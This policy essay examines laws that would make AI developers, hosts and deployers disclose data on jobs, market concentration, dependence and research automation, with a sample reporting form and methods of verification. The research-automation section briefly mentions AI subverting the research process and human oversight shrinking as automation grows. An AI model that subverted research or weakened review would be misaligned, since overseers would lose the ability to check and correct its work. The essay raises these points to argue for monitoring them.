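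Unfilled posts may matter more than layoffs. Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI are "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", as Roll Call reported. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out, so it may have other economic causes. A law that covered only layoffs would miss the wholesaler's ten posts and perhaps most of the effect.

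Palagashvili also proposed two improvements that would avoid asking employers about causes. The government could link firms' survey answers on AI to their actual hiring and wages, and employers could add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Statisticians could then compare firms that had adopted AI with similar firms that had not. If clerical employment fell by 8 per cent at wholesalers that had adopted AI and by 5 per cent at those that had not, the three-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of AI's effect. The estimate could still be wrong, since firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways, but it would not depend on whether managers were willing to admit that AI had caused job losses.

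Developers could make this comparison much more accurate by telling the statistical agency which employers use their models and how heavily. Warner–Budd does not allow this, because the data that companies submit must not identify any employer. It rightly keeps such details out of a public database, but a statistical agency could receive them in confidence and publish only the totals.

### What developers already publish

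Anthropic has published the most detailed usage data on work in its Anthropic Economic Index, a series that began in February 2025. Software matches each conversation in a sample to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The January 2026 edition used a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, all from November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the app conversations and nearly half of the business records.

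The same edition estimated that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 per cent of occupations, up from 36 per cent in early 2025. This does not mean that AI had taken over a quarter of the work in those jobs. If a student asks Claude to draft a lease, the conversation can count towards a lawyer's tasks even though no lawyer was involved.

Anthropic also separates automation, in which the user hands over a task with little discussion, from augmentation, in which the user and the model work on it together. In the app, automation fell from 49 per cent of conversations in August 2025 to 45 per cent in November. Anthropic added features in the meantime, so the change may reflect its product more than how people work. Among businesses that connect their own software, automation made up about three-quarters of use. Even this figure cannot show job losses, because a company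 may automate work that nobody did before.

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), applied similar methods to about 1.1 million conversations. By June 2025, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. Writing accounted for 40 per cent of work-related messages, while computer programming made up only 4.2 per cent of all messages. The study covered consumer accounts but not the versions OpenAI sells to businesses, so it would leave out a firm like the wholesaler if that firm bought a business account.

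A reader who had only Anthropic's figures might think that AI mostly affects programmers, while one who had only OpenAI's might think that it hardly affects them. The companies count different things, as they do for companionship, and have different customers. To combine the figures, an authority would need each company's total volume and a common set of categories.

Developers also choose what to study and when to publish, and they can stop if the results become embarrassing. The studies are still good evidence that compulsory reports are practical. OpenAI's researchers matched about 130,000 users to public information about their jobs, in a secure system that gave results only for groups of at least 100 people. A statistical agency could use the same technique to link usage to employment.

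### How automated research could widen a lead

Developers also use AI to automate their own research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming. The structural risk is that a developer with a better model can do research faster, which gives it a still better model.

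Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival. Its models speed up its research by 50 per cent, while the rival's weaker models speed up the rival's research by 20 per cent. In a year the leader makes 18 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 14.4, so the gap grows from 3 months to 6.6. The leader can protect this advantage by keeping its best model for its own staff. Outsiders would not see the change in sales figures until the next products came out.

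Several things could slow this process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shortage of computing power, or difficulty fitting AI into existing work, could limit the gain. A rival may also be able to rent the leader's model or copy its methods. Nobody knows how strong these limits are, which is a reason to collect data.

A widening gap could intensify racing even if it proved temporary. A developer that expects to fall further behind every month has a reason to hand more research to AI and spend less time checking the results. Chan and colleagues warn that people might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, just as AI produces more work for them to review. If developers came to need very few researchers, a handful of people could also end up making the decisions about dangerous models, with fewer colleagues to object.

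### Measures of research automation

The best-known measure is the share of a developer's code that AI writes. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure from May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50 per cent of new code at Google. Companies can collect such numbers easily, but they may define them differently, and writing code is only one part of research. The measure also becomes less informative as it nears its maximum. A rise from 80 to 95 per cent looks modest, but it cuts the share that people write by three-quarters.

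Staff time saved is closer to what an authority wants to know, but companies usually measure it by asking their staff, whose estimates can be badly wrong. In a survey that Anthropic published in December 2025, its engineers and researchers estimated that Claude made them about 50 per cent more productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to treat staff estimates with caution.

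OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives much fuller figures, mostly on how heavily its research staff use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. These figures measure research inputs, and more agent hours do not necessarily produce more discoveries. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would do in one, or one hour on something that would take a person eight.

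OpenAI also found that the agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output. Together, these figures suggest that AI was doing much of the labour while people still chose the direction, which AI's share of the code could not have shown on its own.

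Companies are less likely to misjudge the computing power they use internally than the time they save, because their systems record it. But a report that covers only one class of model can still mislead. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increased use of those models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An authority that tracked only the most advanced model would have seen a sharp slowdown, although the total had hardly changed. Reports should therefore give both the total and the amount for each class of model.

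Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for four measures in particular:

- how developers use AI in high-stakes decisions;
- incidents in which AI subverts the research process;
- how developers divide their computing power among different uses;
- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, and not to staff.

The capital share would rise if a developer replaced researchers with AI, but also if chips became more expensive, so Chan and colleagues advise reading several measures together. If a developer used AI for more of its important decisions while its staff found more defects in AI-generated work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

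They also suggest tracking safety research separately from work that makes models more capable, since an average could hide a serious gap between the two. For example, a developer might report that AI had sped up its research by 40 per cent when the gain was 50 per cent for new capabilities and almost nothing for safety.

### The proposal to make developers disclose it

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at this use, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

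ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes requiring developers to send the federal government confidential quarterly reports, with an extra report within four business days of discovering a major change in automation. The requirement would apply to developers that reach the state laws' computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

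ARI gives three reasons for treating research automation separately from other risks. Faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner and outpace the government's reviews. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting will be harder to set up later. And companies hold the evidence on whether automated research will speed up without limit or stall, and they have reasons to keep it private.

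The main measures would be ones that outsiders can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each broad category of research. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many researcher hours AI replaced, but only as a supplement. This priority is sensible because people are poor judges of how much time they save. "Autonomous" would need a strict definition, or a developer could avoid the label by having an employee click "approve" on everything an agent did.

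ARI partly deals with this by asking for the share of AI outputs that people examine. If agents made 10,000 changes to a developer's code in one quarter and staff checked 4,000, the share would be 40 per cent. If the agents made 40,000 changes the next quarter and staff again checked 4,000, it would fall to 10 per cent, although staff had done just as much checking. Developers would also have to report whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the outputs, and whether they can step in before the company uses them. California's internal-use summaries need not include any of these figures.

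Proposals differ on how much the public should see. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly, which is firmer than the voluntary approach to jobs data in the bill it supports. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also calls for companies to share information on trends publicly, and for Congress to legislate for transparency about how they manage the risks. ARI would publish only combined results and summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive. Voters and independent researchers could not check the details if they were kept secret, but publishing them could make racing worse if a developer learned that its rival had suddenly pulled ahead. Without a legal duty, companies may also refuse to share the most useful evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of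 what the evaluator METR had used to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

Confidential reports in a common format would also let the government look for signs of racing between developers. If one developer reported a jump in automation and its rivals' rates of human review fell over the next two quarters, the rivals might be cutting corners to keep up. But they might also have better checking tools that reduce the need for human review, so officials would have to ask each developer why it had changed its practice and whether a competitor's progress had influenced the decision.

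## Deciding who reports, to whom and how often

The drafters of a disclosure law have to decide which firms report, to whom, how often, and how much the public sees. A law that requires the right information can still fail to cover the firms that hold it, or send it to an office that cannot use it.

### Which firms have to report

Every reporting law needs a test that decides which firms it covers. The American state laws and the EU's AI Act rely heavily on training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute would almost certainly have fallen below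 the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

Compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial text for the training. The total passes a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the law counts the operations used to generate the text. Failed training runs that restart partway raise a similar question. Two states with the same threshold could count differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer whichever method keeps it below.

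Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample trigger covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of powerful models, and the trigger leaves out start-ups. A company might try to avoid it by dividing research among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and such a split would be easy to notice because only a handful of firms are at the frontier.

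They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to firms that spend far less, and concede that regulating the biggest developers might then not be enough. This gap already exists for structural risks, because a company can become indispensable to its customers without spending much on research.

A threshold based on user numbers measures reach more directly. Stein and colleagues cite the precedent of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and applies its strictest rules to those with more than 45 million active users in the EU. Such a threshold covers a popular product whichever model it runs on, but it works badly for firms that sell to other businesses. The table applies all three thresholds to four invented firms.

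| Firm | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $1 billion a year on AI development | More than 45 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a leading chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company that hosts other firms' models and trains none | No | No | No: it has 5,000 business customers |
| Companion app with 60 million users, built on a small model | No | No | Yes |
| Maker of scan-reading software that most hospitals use | No | No | No: its users are a few thousand doctors |

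Some cloud companies, such as Google, also train leading models, so a compute or spending trigger would cover them as developers. The law would then have to extend their duties to the hosting business, which is easier when the duties attach to the whole company rather than to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as one of the main advantages of their approach. The trigger would still not cover a cloud company that trains no models.

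The simplest fix is to set a separate reporting threshold for each role in the supply chain. The law should base these thresholds on counts that a firm can make from its own records, rather than on market share, which a firm cannot calculate without knowing its rivals' sales. It might cover hosts with more than 1,000 business customers, and application providers with either 45 million users or 20 customers in a critical sector such as hospitals, banks or courts. Firms below these thresholds could answer a single yearly question about customer numbers, so that the authority would notice any that were growing quickly.

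### Which authority receives the reports

Who should receive a piece of information depends on what it is about. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes differential disclosure, in which developers give different information to different audiences. Information about development and deployment, including usage statistics and the fields in which customers use a model, would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file reports themselves. For example, a developer that found its model could help intruders break into hospital networks would warn those other developers without telling them how many hospitals it serves.

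Kolt and colleagues would have facts about deployment, such as usage figures, go only to government. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which has its own reasons for keeping those figures private. But the rule also protects customers, because rivals that can see one another's sales may find it easier to keep prices high. Its weakness, which Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, is that some facts also belong in the group to be shared more widely. A plan to retire a model, for example, is a fact about deployment, but the hospitals that rely on the model need to know about it most.

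Kolt and colleagues want four qualities in a government recipient: it can keep secrets, it understands the technology, it has the resources and legal authority to respond, and it is independent. They add that different bodies may suit different kinds of information. The likely candidates have different strengths:

- A safety regulator can judge reports on how AI is speeding up AI research, but it may have few economists and no power over contracts or mergers.
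- A competition authority can act on market shares and exclusive terms. Firms know that it may later take them to court, so their lawyers will word every answer carefully.
- A financial supervisor can make banks test their backup systems, but it will not see that the same model also runs in hospitals.
- A statistical agency is good at combining figures from thousands of firms and keeping them confidential. It usually cannot order anyone to do anything about the results.
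- Publication lets researchers and journalists find what officials overlook, but competitors read the same pages.

Stein and colleagues suggest the legal powers of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) as a framework for demanding AI data. The most relevant section, *Power to require disclosure by undertakings*, dates from 2017 and lets the statistics board, of which the ONS is the executive office, send a business a written notice demanding information it holds. The notice can name one date or several and specify the format. The business must comply unless doing so might harm national security or would break data protection or surveillance law. Another section, *Offences relating to notices under section 45C or 45D*, makes it a crime to ignore a notice without a reasonable excuse, or to knowingly or recklessly supply materially false figures. The punishment is a fine, and a director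 who agreed to the offence is also guilty.

The ONS could already use this power to ask a cloud company how many AI customers it has in each industry. However, the power covers only information that a business already holds, so the ONS could obtain billing records but not the result of a switching test that nobody has run. It also exempts small businesses, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover, so a team of 15 could run a free app with millions of users and never receive a notice. An AI law would need to require companies to make some new measurements as well as report existing ones, and to base its exemptions on how many people a company's products reach.

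The ONS has been reluctant to compel anyone. In its account of how it obtains data, it admits that it has bought commercial data instead of using its legal powers, and that this makes the supply less reliable where important statistics depend on it. The UK Statistics Authority's *Draft Statistics Statement of Principles and Draft Code of Practice* (2018) helps explain this reluctance. It treats compulsion as a last resort, after every other reasonable approach has failed, including talks between senior staff. It also commits the agency to keep costs in proportion to benefits and to check whether public sources would do. These are sensible limits on a power that covers the whole economy. But for a short list of AI figures that the authority needs every quarter, a legislature would do better to write the duty to report into the statute, so that nobody has to negotiate with each firm.

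The draft commits the agency to publishing its requests by default, though the answers stay confidential. This commitment is worth copying because it would let citizens see whether the state was asking about hospital use of AI, and complain if it was not.

The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* generally forbids the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to disclose information that identifies a person or company, so firms may answer its questions more frankly. But if the ONS discovered that 90 per cent of hospital software relied on one model, it could not name the model to the health ministry unless an exception applied. A law could solve this by having firms file once, through a single website, and by listing in advance which office may see each item, so that firms know who could use it against them. For example, the ONS would receive usage by region, and the competition authority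 would receive contracts.

### The securities-law route

AI disclosure could instead build on what companies already tell investors. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain important events. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI to both forms. They base this on a 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they credit with making companies report attacks sooner and in a more comparable form.

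The proposal has five parts. The SEC would publish guidance on which AI matters companies have to disclose. Form 8-K would gain an item for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Form 10-K would gain a section on how the company manages AI, including its reliance on outside model providers or a single cloud company. Standard electronic tags would let analysts compare thousands of these sections by computer. The SEC would also continue to prosecute misleading claims about AI.

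Rules for listed companies would miss any developer that stays private. Before 2012, a private company generally had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders of record. Congress raised that number to 2,000, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind the vehicle and require a company to report once it has raised a certain amount privately, perhaps $1 billion.

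Current filings support the case for a dedicated item. The study calling for one used a language model to sort 7,856 AI-related Forms 8-K, filed between November 2022 and September 2025, by tone. About two-thirds of those the model could classify were positive. Most concerned deals and financial results, and risks rarely appeared.

Under this approach, companies report what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts consider both how likely an event is and how much it would matter, so a rare disaster can qualify. Strauss and colleagues see this test as a strength because boards and judges already understand it and because, unlike compute thresholds, it concerns real effects on a business rather than abstract capabilities.

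The main objection to a materiality test is that it protects investors and not society. Harm to patients or job applicants matters to investors only if it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost sales. The interests of investors and the public sometimes conflict. If a developer supplies 90 per cent of a country's hospitals, its shareholders may welcome this and its annual report could truthfully present the figure as a strength, even though the hospitals' dependence on one supplier may put patients at risk.

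The test is also applied to one company at a time, while a structural risk may be visible only across many. Suppose 400 listed companies rely on the same model, and a week without it would cost each of them 0.5 per cent of its yearly profit. Each could reasonably decide that this loss is too small to interest its investors. If they all did, none would mention its reliance on the model, and nobody would learn that 400 companies could stop work in the same week.

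Strauss and colleagues accept that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk, but their annual section would still be valuable because it would collect information from deployers, which current laws on frontier models do not cover. A legislature could keep the forms and electronic tags but drop the materiality test for a few facts. Form 8-K already requires companies to report some events, such as bankruptcy, without first judging whether they are material. A legislature could likewise require every listed company to name its three main model suppliers, however minor the company considers them. Public hospitals, courts and schools do not file with the SEC, so another authority would have to ask them for this information.

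### Regular reports, event reports and one-off demands

Regular reports suit anything an authority wants to compare between firms or over time. All firms should report on the same dates, because market shares calculated from one firm's March figures and another's June figures will be wrong. Figures that change faster should be reported more often. If use of a model doubles every six months, a yearly figure will be only a quarter of the true level by the time the next one is due. Quarterly reports are worth the cost for customer numbers and volume, but yearly reports are usually enough for ownership and switching tests.

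A data series is useful only if its definition stays the same. If a host began to count automatic retries as requests, use might appear to jump by 30 per cent overnight. Under the British power, a notice can require a business to consult the statistics board before changing how it collects or supplies the data.

Event reports suit news that would be out of date by the end of the quarter, such as an outage, the withdrawal of a model or a new exclusive contract. Drafters often tie these reports to the release of a new model, but developers constantly adjust existing models, and nobody has a good definition of "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm, whatever they call that decision. Similar wording would help with monitoring dependence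 on AI, because a hospital cares whether its software has started to read scans differently, which the version number may not show.

The weakness of event reports is that the firm decides whether an event qualifies. A host that files nothing for a year may have had no outages, or may have judged them all too small to report. Each regular report should therefore list the events since the last one or state that there were none, so that a firm would have to make a false statement to hide one.

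One-off demands suit questions that officials do not yet know how to put on a form. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships found a clause on equal treatment of models that few people would have thought to ask about in advance. One-off demands are slow, however, and that study took a year. They are also an easy way to test a regular form. The authority could ask three hosts to count their customers in two ways, then adopt the definition that causes less trouble.

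Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report to government at different times than to other recipients. For structural risks, developers often should. A hospital needs to know about an outage within minutes and its regulator within hours, while a competition authority can wait for the quarterly total.

### Common definitions and confidential figures

An authority can add reports together only if firms count the same things. One host might count 900 hospitals with open accounts, while another counts only the 300 that sent a request in the past three months. The form should define an active customer, preferably as one that used the model during the quarter. It should also define tokens, regions and outages.

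Standard industry codes save firms from inventing their own categories. In the British system, code 86 covers all human health activities and 86.10 covers hospitals. The longer code is much more useful for finding dependence, but it puts fewer customers in each group, making them easier to identify.

Suppose a host's reports produce this table of use by hospital groups.

| Region | Customers | Tokens (millions) |
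|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 100 |
| East | 6 | 240 |
| South | 9 | 410 |
| Total | 17 | 750 |

The northern customers are Alder, which used 70 million tokens, and Birch, which used 30 million. The table gives their total of 100 million without naming them. Alder can subtract its own 70 million from that total to learn how much Birch uses the model, and Birch can work out Alder's use the same way. If the two compete for patients or staff, each learns something about the other's plans. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statisticians, gives the same example with two mining companies.

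If the agency removes only the northern figure, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other regions from the total (750 − 240 − 410 = 100), so the agency would have to remove a second region's figure as well. It could instead merge North and East into one region with eight customers and 340 million tokens. Alder could then learn only that the other seven customers used 270 million tokens between them. Merging is usually better for monitoring because it keeps information that removing the figures would lose, but it would not show whether the North had become unusually dependent.

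Statistical agencies treat a figure as safe to publish only if it combines data from a minimum number of contributors, usually three according to SDCTools. In Britain, the law on compulsory business surveys points to a minimum of five, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026). Companies in the same group count as one contributor, so a hospital chain with four subsidiaries counts only once.

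A minimum number does not help if one customer dominates. Suppose the six eastern customers used 230, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 million tokens. The second-largest can subtract its own 4 million from the total of 240 million and estimate the largest at 236 million, which is within 3 per cent of the truth. The p% rule prevents this. It treats a figure as safe only if the total, minus the two largest contributions, is at least p per cent of the largest:

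total − largest − second largest ≥ (p ÷ 100) × largest

The left side is the amount all the smaller customers used, which is the only source of error in the second-largest customer's estimate. Here it is 240 − 230 − 4, or 6. With p set at 10, the right side is 23, so the agency should not publish the figure. The Government Analysis Function reports that agencies typically set p between 5 and 25. It advises them to keep the exact value secret, because knowing it would help someone make a closer estimate.

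This is a serious problem for a law about market concentration, because an agency could publish sales totals for competitive markets but not for the most concentrated ones. Suppose three developers sell AI to hospitals, with sales of 90, 8 and 2. The p% rule blocks the agency from publishing the total, because 100 − 90 − 8 is only 2, well below the required 9. If four developers had sales of 25 each, the agency could publish it.

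The authority that receives the reports would still see everything in them and could act on it. To inform the public, the agency could ask the dominant firm for written consent to publish, which British law allows, but a firm with 90 per cent of a market has little reason to agree. It would be better for the legislature to decide in advance that some figures about suppliers are public, such as whether any developer has more than half of a sector. The usual rules could still protect the customers.

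The agency can prevent many other leaks in two ways. It should always use the same regions and industry codes, because anyone could compare a table for "East" with one for "East without its largest city" and work out the city's figures. It should also round customer counts, for instance to the nearest five, so that a reader cannot tell whether a small group contains three customers or seven.

Delaying publication also helps, because a figure that is six months old reveals less about a firm's current plans. The Government Analysis Function notes that recent data may be very valuable to competitors. The 91-day delay in the Workforce Transparency Act comes before companies submit their figures. It would be better to delay publication instead, so that officials see a problem at once and competitors see the figures later. Delay does not make an unsafe table safe, though, because Alder would still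 eventually learn what Birch used.

### A sample reporting form

The illustrative form below applies these choices to the measures of concentration, dependence and automation from the earlier sections. No legislature has adopted it, and a pilot would have to test its deadlines and thresholds. A company with several roles would file one form and complete every line that applies to it.

| Item | Reporter | Recipient | Frequency | What the public sees |
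|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners, votes, board seats and funding conditions | Developer | Competition authority | Yearly, and within 30 days of a change | Names and percentages |
| 2. Revenue by product, type of customer and country, with partner sales at the price the final customer paid | Developer and host | Competition authority | Quarterly | Market totals, and whether any firm has more than half |
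| 3. Active customers and tokens, by model, industry code and region | Host | Statistical agency and competition authority | Quarterly | Tables with small groups merged, after three months |
| 4. Chips in use, owned and rented, and spare capacity | Developer and host | Competition authority and sector regulators | Every six months | National totals |
| 5. Exclusive terms and minimum spending commitments | Developer and host | Competition authority | Within 30 days of signing | The parties and the length of the agreement |
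| 6. Model, version, host and backup behind each product in a critical sector, the number of customers, and the last switching test | Application provider | Financial supervisor or other sector regulator | Yearly, and when the model or host changes | Share of the sector that relies on the most-used model |
| 7. Outages and planned withdrawals of models | Host for outages; developer for withdrawals | Sector regulators and affected customers | Within 24 hours of an outage; six months before a withdrawal | Everything except customers' names |
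| 8. Volume of use by type of task | Developer and application provider | Statistical agency | Quarterly | National totals, after three months |
| 9. Hires, departures and vacancies by occupation, and AI products in use | Deployers with more than 50 staff | Statistical agency | Yearly | Totals by industry and region |
| 10. Share of research computing that runs autonomous AI work, and share of AI output that staff check | Developer | Safety regulator | Quarterly, and within four business days of a major change | Combined figures for all developers |

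A legislature that wanted a shorter form could start with items 3 and 6. Hosts already hold most of the data for item 3 in their billing records. Item 6 would take more work from application providers, but it is the only item that links a product to its underlying model. In the earlier example of five hospital products, it would have shown the health ministry that four of them ran on one model, and which of the four could not switch in time. Items 9 and 10 would be the hardest to introduce, because employers and developers would have to agree on what counts as an AI product and what counts as autonomous work.

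## Checking that reports are true and informative

A report to an authority can be false, incomplete or too general to be useful. Suppose a host's models serve 140 of a country's 200 hospitals, 60 directly and 80 through other companies' products. If the host reports 90 hospitals, the report is false. If it reports only the 60 it serves directly, the report omits the most important information. If it writes that it "serves a range of healthcare customers", the sentence is true but is boilerplate, so general that it could appear in any host's report.

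Outsiders can rarely tell how many reports are false, because they would need to know the true figures. But they can measure omissions and boilerplate by reading what companies publish, and three recent studies have done so on a large scale.

### How companies report AI risks

For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 British listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. Software picked out about 24,000 passages that mentioned AI. A language model sorted these by whether they described the company's use of AI, a risk, a supplier or a past harm, and rated how specific they were. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" counted as boilerplate. A substantive passage had to explain how the risk arises and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, such as £5 million set aside to make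 three AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a certain date.

The share of reports that mentioned an AI risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk substantively, about a tenth of those that mentioned it. Britain's Financial Reporting Council already advises companies to describe the risks specific to them, but advice alone has not prevented boilerplate.

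The reports contain a little information about structural risks. In 2025, 12.2 per cent mentioned a risk from AI suppliers and 8.5 per cent a risk to the workforce. Companies mostly named a few large suppliers, led by Microsoft. That fits other evidence of concentration, but Microsoft also hosts other developers' models, so naming it does not show which model a company relies on. Only seven reports in the whole collection described harm that AI had already caused.

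These figures are better for showing trends than exact levels. Jaworski and Sutton checked the language model against 474 passages that one person had labelled. The model found 97 per cent of the passages about risk, and 82 per cent of the passages it labelled as risks were correct. For suppliers, only 67 per cent of its labels were correct. The person also reconsidered every disagreement after seeing the model's answer, which may make the model look more accurate than it is.

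The 4.3 per cent figure may also understate how many reports contain something useful, because each report received the rating given to most of its passages. One with five vague passages and two specific ones did not count as substantive. The rating measures how detailed a report is, not whether it is true, so a company that invented the £5 million would have scored just as well.

American annual reports follow the same pattern. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) analysed more than 30,000 Forms 10-K and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2024. Companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, and many gave little detail about how they were reducing them. A company that reports a competitive risk usually means that a rival might use AI better. An authority monitoring concentration needs information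 from the rival that is winning, but that company has no reason to report this risk because its investors don't face it.

*Unmitigated?* looked beyond annual reports, gathering 539 documents, including ethics principles and governance policies, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. It checked each company against a list of 24 AI risks and counted a risk as acknowledged if the company recognised that it existed or was relevant, even without describing a response. Of the largest 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none of the risks. The estimated figure for the largest 1,000 is 62 per cent, plus or minus 8 points.

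The study also compared companies' statements with the views of 272 AI risk experts. The experts ranked the centralisation of power and competitive dynamics, which companies almost never mention, among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, but an authority that relied on voluntary statements would learn almost nothing about the centralisation of power or competitive dynamics.

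In all three studies, most of the firms use AI but do not develop it. The samples also exclude companies that are not publicly traded, which in early 2026 included OpenAI and Anthropic. The studies are therefore good evidence of how companies that use AI would respond to a loosely worded disclosure duty, but weak evidence of how leading developers would.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers developers directly, whether or not they are publicly traded. Its researchers check 100 indicators and give each company one point for every indicator it discloses adequately. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle.

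Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The weakest areas are more informative than the average. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. To measure dependence, an authority most needs data on usage, and developers have had three years of public scoring in which to publish more of it. IBM's score suggests that commercial firms can disclose far more than most choose to.

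The index gives a company credit for disclosing an item without checking whether the item is true. Checking requires someone with access to the company's records, or an independent source to compare the disclosure with.

### What each method of checking can detect

| Method | False figures | Omissions | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yes, if the auditor sees the original records | Only if the auditor also starts from records outside the report | Only if the law sets a standard of detail |
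| Inspection | Yes | Yes, if officials know what to look for | Yes: officials can ask for the missing detail |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward | Yes, on the same condition | Rarely |
| Penalties | Deter them but do not find them | Deter them if the law names the item | Hardly at all |
| Outside data | Large errors only | Often | No |

An auditor usually checks a sample. If a host has put 5 per cent of its customers under the wrong industry code, an auditor who examines 60 customers at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But a sample drawn from the host's own report can't reveal customers that the host left out, however large it is. To find those, the auditor has to start from invoices or bank receipts and check that each customer in them appears in the report. A law should require both tests. Illinois's audit,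 described earlier, covers whether a developer has followed its safety framework, so it would need a wider remit to include either test.

An audit also needs a claim that can be right or wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where even the methods of measurement are disputed. Counts of customers, chips and outages are much easier to audit, provided that the law defines these terms.

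Inspection powers let officials ask questions that are not on the reporting form. An inspector could find from a host's billing database that it had counted a chain of 40 hospitals as one customer. The AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer and test a general-purpose model, but testing a model would not reveal who relies on it, so access to business records is more useful than access to models for monitoring structural risks. Inspections need skilled staff, so an authority might carry out a few at random each year and others where reported figures look odd.

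Whistleblowers can reveal a lie that an auditor might miss because the company has also falsified its records. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for them. It covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales analyst who knew that a usage figure was false would have to rely on the state's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, which applies only if some law required the figure to be accurate. A disclosure law should therefore protect anyone who reports a false disclosure. It could also offer rewards, as American securities law does. Under that law, a whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million.

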